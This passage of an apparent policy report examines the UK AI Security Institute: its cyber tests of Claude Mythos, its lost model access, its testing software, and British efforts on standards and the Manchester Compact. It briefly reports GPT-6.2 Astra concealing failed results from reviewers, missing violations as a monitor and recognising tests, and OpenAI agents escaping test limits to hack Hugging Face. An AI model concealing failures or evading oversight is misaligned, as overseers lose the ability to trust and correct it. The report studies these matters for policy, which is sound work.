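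AISI's job advertisements have offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about $350,000 (£255,000), often with shares on top. AISI could afford to match that salary, since paying it to 100 people would cost about £26 million a year. The obstacles are more likely to be civil-service pay rules and the lack of shares.

Companies can therefore hire away the best staff, and senior advisers leave government too. In a UK Parliament letter, the chair of the MPs' committee expresses concern that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, has taken a global lobbying role.

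People also move from AI developers to AISI, which recruited Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving, a leading safety researcher, from Google DeepMind. Some researchers accept lower pay because they can examine models from several rival companies, an opportunity no developer could offer them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite its salaries. Britain may benefit even if researchers stay only a few years, provided that AISI keeps recruiting and retains the tests they developed.

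### The April 2026 test of Claude Mythos

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making Mythos Preview sound formidable when it announced the model on 7 April 2026, and some sceptics thought it was exaggerating. They later pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts.

The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the AI Security Institute (AISI) could compare Mythos directly with its predecessors, because it had early access to Mythos and had given models the same kinds of cyber test since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

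The simpler kind is called "capture the flag". The testers hide a piece of text, the flag, inside a computer system, and the model can reach it only by finding and exploiting a weakness. AISI's tasks have four levels of difficulty, from tasks for people with some technical knowledge to tasks for experts. At the upper two levels, each model made five attempts, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

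Each of these tasks tests a single skill, whereas a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. The testers connected Mythos to the network and told it to attack.

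Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average is a better guide to the improvement than the success rate, because three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Results kept improving with more tokens up to the limit of 100 million, so an attacker with more money could probably have got further.

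A second network, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial site, where computers control physical machinery. Mythos failed to complete the exercise because it got stuck in the part that involves ordinary office computing, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Both networks were easier targets than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, they lacked some common security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would defeat a well-defended network.

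AISI published the scores, these limitations and some practical advice for organisations, such as installing security updates promptly, restricting access and keeping logs. It did not publish the terms of its access to the model, such as how long the testers had it or whether Anthropic could read the text before publication. AISI has to keep some other details secret, because a published attack could help criminals and a published task could end up in a model's training data.

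It is hard to say how much the test changed. On 15 April, two ministers warned businesses that AI could now find weaknesses that had once taken rare expertise to find (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). In Washington, officials began considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Both moves followed the Mythos announcement, and ministers would have had AISI's findings by then. But Anthropic's own claims might have been enough to prompt both moves, and the company had decided to restrict the model before AISI published anything.

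The clearest effect was on AISI's own work. It planned new simulated networks with active defenders and real-time monitoring, because undefended networks would soon be too easy. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. The model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The increase from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

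AISI also revised its estimate of how fast AI is getting better at hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that these capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. They would grow nearly threefold in a year at the slower pace and nearly sixfold at the faster one. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster estimate, although AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Defenders can use such estimates to plan their repairs.

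### How AISI lost access in September

AISI's access to models has always depended on developers' goodwill. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute back to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where Rishi Sunak listened to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI has since signed access agreements with the major developers, but no British law obliges them to hand over a model.

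In September 2026, goodwill was no longer enough to get AISI every new model. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham faced questions in Parliament after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had tested them.

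The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports that an official justified the request to Politico by saying "because they're American companies". Anthropic offered its new model, Mythos 5.1, only to a set of American organisations. The story appeared two days after Burnham met Trump at the United Nations, so good relations between the two leaders gave AISI little protection.

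The US then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a report in the Telegraph on 11 October that developers could again give AISI their models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was probably longer, because Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1 when the first report appeared.

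The episode weakens the fifth premise, because another government can interrupt AISI's testing, Britain's best example of leadership, with a request. A British law making tests compulsory would give AISI a stronger legal basis for testing the companies' models, but the companies would still have to obey an American order.

AISI can still test many models without special permission. It can run open-weight models on its own machines, as it did with two Chinese ones, and test closed models as soon as they go on general sale. It would still find flaws, but only after criminals could use the models too. This would not work for models like Mythos 5.1, which foreigners cannot use even after launch.

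Companies also have reasons to want AISI's tests. The tests are free, some of the specialists who run them know things that a company cannot legally know, and a public body's judgement is more credible than a company's own. By the end of November, AISI had results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It may have obtained them only after the release, so they are only weak evidence that early access is back to normal.

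### Do developers act on the results?

Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but only its developer can change it. The MPs' committee points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee a company will act if it disagrees with AISI about whether a model is safe.

Developers do seem to repair specific weaknesses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count dozens of vulnerabilities that AISI has identified in tests before release, and a minister also mentioned a large number in an answer to MPs in March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September 2025, OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on ways round ChatGPT Agent's biological-weapons safeguards, and that it had changed the product in response to some of them.

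Such repairs are useful, but they require little sacrifice from a company, which usually wants to make them anyway. Stronger evidence of AISI's influence would be a developer acting against its commercial interests because of AISI's findings, for example by postponing a profitable release. No such case is well documented. Confidential advice might have had this effect, but the public cannot credit AISI for it without evidence.

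Developers also know far more about their models than AISI does. They have the training data, the records of failed experiments and months of experience with each version, so an outside team that briefly tests a nearly finished model can miss a great deal. METR's staff needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to assess how fast its research was moving, and the company still redacted much of the evidence.

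The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. An agent that writes a company's code can cause trouble inside the company long before anyone tests it for release. The institute wants to work with developers on better practices for this period and says it is not trying to impose requirements.

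AISI knows some things that a developer does not. It has tested models from rival companies with the same tasks, so it can tell whether one company's safeguards are unusually weak. It can also draw on intelligence about what hostile states and terrorists are attempting. AISI earns nothing from a launch, but it needs the companies' cooperation, so it might hesitate to embarrass them.

More openness would help establish how much AISI achieves. For each model, it could publish the number of serious weaknesses it reported, how many the developer fixed before release, and which recommendations the developer rejected. It could also repeat the attacks to check the fixes, and publish all of this some months later without describing the attacks.

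The interruption in September offers another way to test whether AISI's work before release makes a difference. AISI could examine the models it missed and check whether they have more unrepaired weaknesses than the models it saw before release. The comparison would be suggestive at best, because there are so few models and American agencies test them as well.

MPs have had trouble holding AISI to account. In September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that it had asked for a meeting in July and had only just been offered a date, when Parliament was not sitting. AISI has reasons to be discreet because it relies on companies' trust, but politicians will find it hard to defend its budget if they cannot find out what the money buys.

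### Software, reports and research grants

Inspect, AISI's free testing software, may have spread British influence further than any single evaluation. A tester supplies a set of tasks, the tools the model may use and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect then runs the tasks on the tester's chosen model, inside a sealed-off computer if necessary, and records every step. Two teams in different countries can therefore run the same test and, if their results differ, find out why.

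Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the US. They think it could become the industry standard if the government keeps paying for it. Because the software is free, Britain gets no licence fees and cannot withhold it from anyone. But AISI has more say than others over how it develops, and British engineers get early experience of a tool that foreign employers also use.

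AISI also summarised two years of tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, launched in December 2025. The report was meant to replace speculation with a public assessment based on evidence, according to Computer Weekly. Models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier, according to DIGIT. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that models were also helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.

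The same report found progress on safety. AISI's testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tried, but some newer models took them hours instead of minutes. That is consistent with developers learning from the tests, although they also had their own reasons to improve. The report's estimate that cyber capabilities double every eight months was out of date within about two months, so annual publication is too slow for the people who most need the numbers.

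AISI also funds outside scientists through its Alignment Project, which supports research into making AI systems do what their developers intend and keeping them under human control. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million from backers including the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic, and offered up to £1 million per project. £1 million is a substantial grant for a university team, though it would pay for little at a frontier company. Much of this research involves mathematics or experiments on small models, so a shortage of chips hinders it less than it would hinder frontier training.

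The *International AI Safety Report* is another asset. AISI provides its secretariat, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. The report summarises the scientific evidence without recommending policies, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming.

The shared report gives Britain some influence because ministers elsewhere can begin negotiations from an agreed account of the facts. Britain would get more credit for a report of its own, but other governments would be less likely to accept it. AI also changes faster than the climate, so shorter updates have had to come out between the main editions.

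### Institutes in other countries

Ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. These bodies differ a good deal in what they do and what powers they have.

| Body | Started | Main work | Power to demand a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | tests of unreleased models, safety research, testing software | none |
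| US institute in the Commerce Department | 2023–24 | tests of American and Chinese models, technical standards | none of its own, but the department can use export controls |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024 | testing guidance for companies, coordination between ministries | none |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | research, largely through grants and public laboratories | none |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024 | testing methods, including tests in several Asian languages | none |
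| EU AI Office | 2024 | enforcement of the EU's AI Act | yes, with fines |

The UK has the most funding in this group and the most experience with unreleased models. Bloomberg, as quoted by Stan, calls AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Canada began with C$50 million over five years, about £5 million a year. Singapore built its institute around an existing university research centre, and Japan's does more to help companies test their own systems than to examine unreleased frontier models itself.

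The American institute is the only one that could easily overtake AISI, because it is close to the developers, can draw on much larger intelligence agencies and belongs to a government that can hold back a release. It appears to have been renamed for a second time, since AISI now refers to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as one of its partners. The two institutes also cooperate, and have tested models together.

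The White House works less openly than AISI, and only companies that take part in its vetting scheme will know the details (Fortune, 2026). A Brazilian or Indian official who wants to know how dangerous Mythos is can read AISI's account of it. As long as Washington keeps its assessments secret, AISI can be useful to countries that neither superpower will brief.

Unlike AISI, the EU's AI Office has legal powers to demand information, evaluate models itself and recommend fines. Yet AISI had access to Mythos before Anthropic offered it to the EU, partly because the EU could not enforce its rules for such models until August 2026. If the EU's powers now get it access to models earlier than AISI gets through goodwill, legal authority will look more valuable than experience.

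Other middle powers can copy parts of the British model cheaply. In November 2025, Australia was planning to open its own institute early the next year (HSF Kramer, 2025). By May 2026, the institute had agreed with AISI to share information and cooperate (GovTech Review, *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, 2026). Australia can download Inspect for free and hire a few dozen people for a fraction of the cost of a data centre.

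Access to models and experienced staff are harder to copy. A developer will not want to support a dozen testing teams before every launch, and each extra team makes a leak more likely. London's concentration of AI researchers also gives AISI more people to recruit from than institutes in Canberra or Ottawa have. Smaller institutes may therefore do better if they specialise, as Singapore has done with languages, and rely on AISI for the most sensitive tests. Britain would then remain the leader, but if Washington cut off AISI's access, the institutes relying on it would lose those tests too.

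### AISI's letter of 29 November

Late in 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) gave the government a sobering account of what safety research can do. Henry de Zoete is AISI's director and Nate Burnikell its research director. Burnham asked them to publish the letter, and it appeared the next day.

The directors told him that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). Current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026), and there is no reliable evidence that they will work on more capable systems. The directors thought AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they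 said they were "highly uncertain".

Some of their evidence came from the companies. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Neither figure directly measures progress. OpenAI's reflects how much its agents ran and the price it puts on them, not how much they discovered. Anthropic's depends on what counts as AI "leading" work. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic gives some independent support, but only for that company.

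In AISI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes concealed failed results from the people reviewing its work. When checking records of AI behaviour for known safety violations, it missed them in about a fifth of cases, and more often under some conditions. Companies increasingly use one AI system to check another. If agents do more of the research and other agents do more of the checking, people may not notice when both go wrong.

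The model also showed signs in most runs of recognising that it was being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass an evaluation and still cause harm in use. Bad behaviour in a test is still good evidence of a problem, because the model has done it, but good behaviour is much weaker evidence of safety. AISI's results are therefore better grounds for holding a model back than for releasing it.

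This limits what Britain can offer for now, but it also points to a field in which no country is far ahead. Every government would benefit from better ways to test and oversee AI, and researchers can work on many of them without a gigawatt of chips. They would still need access to strong models and, for some experiments, to the weights, which only the developer can provide if the model is closed.

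The Prime Minister's Office says Burnham responded by calling for international agreement and opening AISI's expertise to other countries. It also says AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. AISI's hundred or so technical experts will have to do this work while also testing new models, which arrive every few weeks.

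## Standards, law and diplomacy

AISI can show that a model is dangerous, but it cannot require the developer to build a safer one. Its methods will change how others build AI only if they become part of something developers have to take notice of, such as a technical standard, a law or a political declaration.

| Form | Who writes it | What happens to a company that ignores it | Usual time to produce |
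|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | engineers, companies and officials, in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | nothing by law, but customers and insurers may turn it away | about three years at ISO |
| Law | a parliament | fines or exclusion from the market | a year or more |
| Political declaration | ministers and diplomats | criticism | weeks or months |

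AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, could lead to a standard, a law or a declaration. A standard for such tests would specify how well defended the network must be, how many attempts the model gets and what the testers must record. It would have to leave out the network itself, because a particular test can become too easy for models within months. A law could then require developers to run the test before launching a model and to add safeguards if it scores above a certain level. In a declaration, governments would probably say only that they support independent tests of hacking skills, leaving the details to whoever writes the standard.

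Banking rules went through all three stages. After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders promised that banks would hold more capital. A committee of supervisors in Basel worked out the ratios, and national lawmakers made them binding. This took years, and the US, the EU and the UK have all postponed some of the rules.

Britain is well placed to influence standards. Its national standards body, BSI, votes at ISO and stayed in the main European standards organisations after Brexit. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an approved European standard is presumed to comply with the matching rule, so a British test method included in such a standard could acquire legal weight in 27 countries. But large American companies can send far more people to standards committees than AISI can. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also thinks Britain could become a global leader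 in exporting AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are safe and work properly.

### The Brussels effect

The EU can also influence foreign companies through the size of its market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide, even where no other government asks them to. Two comparisons explain most of it:

a company stays in the market if: profit there > cost of complying there

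it complies everywhere if: cost of keeping two versions > extra cost of complying elsewhere

With about 450 million fairly rich consumers, the EU usually passes the first test. Whether it passes the second depends on the rule. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main rights in the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, to its customers worldwide. Apple, by contrast, withheld several AI features from European iPhones for months after launching them in the US. A rule about how European employers use hiring software need not affect anyone elsewhere, but it is harder to confine the effects of requiring tests before a model's release, because developers normally sell the same model everywhere.

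The AI Act contains both types of rule, and the 2026 amendments mostly delayed the first. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that duties for "high-risk" systems will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. Few companies will redesign their products worldwide to meet duties that have already been postponed once.

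The EU kept its timetable for the rules on general-purpose models and has had some success with them. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its code of practice, which commits them to assessing and reducing severe risks. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026), from the newsletter A Moveable Feed, reports that European institutions had begun sending requests for information to dozens of AI companies. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, considers the safety chapter an effective tool but doubts that the EU will enforce it if it becomes a real burden on developers, because they can ask the US government to step in.

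It is also hard to tell how much of the companies' behaviour is due to Brussels, because American states now regulate them at home. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same date, and in 2028 Illinois will become the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

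These laws make it easier for Britain to ask for the same information, since the companies must already produce most of it. But the laws may not last. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), notes that President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI.

The UK market is much smaller than the EU's. Britain produces about 3.4% of the world's output. If it also accounts for 3.4% of OpenAI's annual revenue of more than $40 billion, British customers bring in roughly $1.4 billion a year. OpenAI would surely spend a few million on extra tests to keep that business, but it would hardly delay a worldwide launch or change its training methods. It could offer Britain a restricted version instead. Apple did something similar in February 2025, when it withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from British customers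 after the Home Office reportedly demanded access to users' data.

Britain has more influence when a company cannot split its business by country. In 2023 the UK's competition regulator blocked Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. To get approval, Microsoft agreed to let another company hold the cloud-streaming rights to Activision's games in most of the world. But Microsoft badly wanted the deal and could not easily complete it without British approval, whereas an AI developer can launch elsewhere first.

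### Britain's promised AI law

In July 2024, Keir Starmer's new government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, it had not introduced a bill (Heaton, 2026, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*). Wilkinson and colleagues say the government concentrated on attracting American investment instead.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face. That autumn, in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were enough. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), called for new legislation and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. Its full report,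 *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes existing law as patchy and confused. Many regulators deal with some of AI's harms, but none coordinates the others, and developers can too easily pass legal liability to the businesses that use their systems.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was noncommittal in a letter of 23 September to the chair of the business committee, saying he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). He sounded more sceptical at Labour's party conference. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

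John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. The law does not ban AI training. A developer may use material that it owns or has licensed, but it risks a civil lawsuit if it copies other material without permission. British copyright law also has little effect on training elsewhere. The photo agency Getty dropped its claim that Stability AI had illegally trained an image generator on Getty's pictures, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Copyright may therefore discourage a British frontier developer, but it does not protect the British public from dangerous models trained abroad.

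*Guardrails for growth*, the business committee's report on frontier AI, published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. The government has not defined which risks are acceptable, and nobody has a legal right to inspect a model before release, demand independent proof of a developer's safety claims or halt deployment. Developers do not have to report incidents or show that a model is safe before launch. The other gaps concern the use of unreleased models inside companies, the release of open weights, compensation for victims and protection for whistleblowers.

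British law could close some of these gaps. Parliament can protect whistleblowers at Google DeepMind's London office and give the public a right to sue over harm suffered in Britain. But a power to stop deployment would cover only British sales and could not undo the release of a model's weights. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction, so it also wants an international convention on AI safety. It has asked for evidence on how the UK could secure one in 2027.

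Governments normally have two months to answer a committee, so a formal reply is not due until mid-January. The Prime Minister gave a partial answer on 30 November, when he told senior MPs that countries should agree common principles before Britain passed further laws. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the government has no timetable for an AI bill. The government's response to the human rights committee, published ten days earlier, relied on existing specialist regulators. Burnham said the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, allows ministers to add requirements later, but he accepted that it does not fully deal with AI. The bill mainly covers protecting essential services from attack, rather than how developers train and test models.

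Britain has some reason to wait before passing a detailed law, which might clash with whatever other countries agree and could annoy Washington just before the negotiations. But those risks are poor reasons to delay rules on incident reporting and access for testers. Almost any international agreement would include incident reporting, which California already requires and New York will require from January. Rules on access would at least mean that AISI no longer depended on goodwill alone.

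### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the US and China, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain takes over the presidency from the US after the leaders' meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, a date given in Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). The leaders are due to meet in Manchester in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails", which come to roughly this:

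- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and criminals and other bad actors cannot get hold of it.

AISI's proposed standards are due before the Miami meeting. Since nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably behave as intended, a standard for the first guardrail can at best describe good practice. Incident reporting is much easier to standardise. Governments would have to agree what counts as an incident, who must hear about it and how soon. AISI has most to teach others about independent checks, which are also the part that developers and their governments are most likely to resist. The last guardrail is an aspiration, and a test for it is hard to imagine.

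The timetable is slow for such a fast-moving technology. At the pace AISI estimated in February, AI's hacking capabilities would grow about fivefold between the two summits. Burnham told MPs that governments might have to start work on safeguards before the Manchester summit.

Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises an analysis by Politico, says Britain's first task will be to get agreement on technical standards. It also describes disagreements within the government and pressure from technology companies. Brown had a great advantage over Burnham because banks had already failed on both sides of the Atlantic by the time the leaders met in London in April 2009, and Washington wanted a deal too.

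The American position in 2026 is much less helpful. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026), Stan reports that a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. A few days later, according to A Moveable Feed, G20 representatives approved American-backed guidelines favouring "flexible" governance, and China signed them too. Trump has since softened his tone, saying in November that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

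A technical standard might still be acceptable to Washington, because it needs no new international body and does not bind anyone until a country writes it into law. Burnham's decision to begin with standards is therefore sensible. For the same reasons, an agreement could have little effect, since each government would be free to decide that its own companies already comply.

China's public language is close to Burnham's. In its account of the November talks, China said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. But Wilkinson and colleagues argue that Beijing cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. China could easily sign the first guardrail and refuse to let anyone check its compliance. Its leaders also have ambitions in AI governance, and Brookings' *A summer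 of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two superpowers as moving further apart. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that rival regimes led by the G7 and China could split AI standards. A developer selling in both markets would then have to satisfy two sets of tests.

Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). That same week he announced that the UK was building an AI defence partnership with the US (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Chinese diplomats will presumably regard him as a US ally. He may still be useful to both countries as a host, but neither needs Britain in order to talk to the other. Axios reported in September that the US and China had agreed to set up their own dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

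If one of them refuses to sign, the UK could try to form a smaller group with France, Germany, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Together, the seven countries produce almost a fifth of the world's output, and developers would find it much harder to give up that market. But France and Germany share their AI rules with the rest of the EU, so the EU would have to take part, and it already has a law it would want others to copy.

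### From Bletchley to Delhi

Four earlier summits give some idea of how much a signed text is worth.

| Summit | What participants agreed | What they then did |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with the US and China among them, recognised serious risks from frontier AI | several founded testing institutes, and experts began the *International AI Safety Report* |
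| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks; ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes | most of the large Western developers published frameworks by early 2025, and the institutes formed a network |
| Paris, February 2025 | about 60 countries backed open and inclusive AI; the US and UK refused to sign | little new regulation; the EU proposed delaying parts of its AI Act later that year |
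| Delhi, February 2026 | more than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed voluntary initiatives on sharing AI's benefits | by September, the US was urging the G20 not to create oversight bodies |

Before Bletchley, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that the meeting would not produce a regulatory framework but might be an important first step. That was about right. The institutes and the scientific report lasted because governments gave them staff and budgets, while promises that depended on continuing goodwill did worse. The companies at Bletchley accepted that governments should test their models before release, but several months later most had not let AISI do so.

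The focus had changed by the Paris summit. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes a meeting meant to signal commitment to accelerating AI, with less appetite for significant regulation. Britain, which had started the summit series, refused to sign the main agreement, partly on the grounds that the text did too little about national security.

The safety frameworks are the best evidence for this kind of diplomacy. Anthropic published an early one in September 2023, setting out which dangerous abilities would trigger stronger safeguards. The British government asked other companies to publish their policies before Bletchley, and in the Seoul commitments companies promised to publish frameworks by a deadline. California then made frameworks compulsory for large developers, and New York followed. Within about two years, a voluntary practice had become a legal duty in the companies'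 home country. Britain helped bring this about without threatening anyone or offering a large market, though it deserves only part of the credit, because some companies would have published frameworks anyway and California's legislators had their own experts.

### Does safety diplomacy backfire?

In a January 2026 essay, Leicht thinks middle powers should give up trying to influence how the superpowers develop AI. The essay is mainly advice to AI safety campaigners, but the argument applies equally to a prime minister.

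Leicht argues that the Brussels effect works best when few politicians are paying attention. Mid-level officials can agree on technical rules, companies then spend money on complying, and by the time opponents notice, the rules are difficult to remove. The GDPR may have succeeded in this way. But AI now has the attention of presidents, and Washington watches closely for foreign attempts to regulate its technology companies. Leicht thinks agreements at the UN do no better, because the UN has no real power over something a major country opposes.

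Leicht also considers a far more aggressive plan from the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI, under which middle powers would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Leicht says the groups are honest about the pressure required, but that the plan seems politically impossible because each country would gain so much by abandoning the others.

Trying and failing also does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as "European-style" imports. At home, a government worried about growth and defence will stop listening to people who want to use its scarce influence to benefit the whole world. Those people then have less say over things the country can control, such as protecting its citizens from criminals who use AI.

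One reply is that European law only sets conditions for entering a market and leaves foreign developers free to do as they like elsewhere. Leicht answers that this distinction means little if the market is too valuable to leave and a developer must change its methods to enter it. Supporters of the UN's proposed "red lines", a list of things AI must never do, say an agreed text will be ready when politicians begin to take the danger seriously. Leicht does not believe any American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. Chatham House is more hopeful about joint action by middle powers, but such action would not by itself change American policy.

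Events since January support both sides. Trump did become more willing to discuss guardrails, but with Xi, and the White House interrupted AISI's access to American models with a single request. Leicht's objections, however, apply mainly to pressure. A company may welcome a well-designed British test if it reassures customers, or if American states accept the result in an audit. Such standards do little harm to Britain's credibility in Washington, whereas a campaign to constrain American developers from outside could do much more, especially if Burnham presented it that way to win support at home.

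### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues agree with Leicht that the superpowers will not accept binding limits under present conditions, but they think a serious accident or attack could make governments suddenly willing to cooperate, as earlier disasters did. Their examples include the financial crisis and the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England and led countries to strengthen their cyber authorities. They cite the response to COVID-19 as a warning that a crisis can also produce confusion. They argue that countries do best when the institutions, experts and monitoring systems are already in place.

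After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, for example, governments took only until September to adopt two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them respond. They moved this quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years. Hardly anyone had been eager to make those guidelines binding before the explosion.

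For AI, the Chatham House paper recommends drafting treaties in advance, in separate parts that governments could adopt quickly. It also calls for secure channels between officials, and technical means of shutting down a model or distributing repairs. It proposes giving institutes such as AISI formal duties in an emergency, with conditions that trigger them and democratic oversight of their use. Britain would need legislation for this even if the G20 agreed to nothing.

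After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences, and promised to consider bringing government services under the new cyber rules, but he did not announce a law on frontier models. An incident in one country is apparently not enough to change the politics of AI, and it would be reckless to count on a larger one happening in time and doing only limited damage.

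The Manchester Compact could be a draft for such a moment even if its first version is weak. A short agreement on reporting incidents would be the obvious place to start, because it does not require anyone to hand over model weights. It would still need American and Chinese signatures, as Krasodomski points out, but the Soviet Union signed both nuclear conventions even though it had been slow to admit what happened at Chernobyl.

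## Adoption and specialised AI industries

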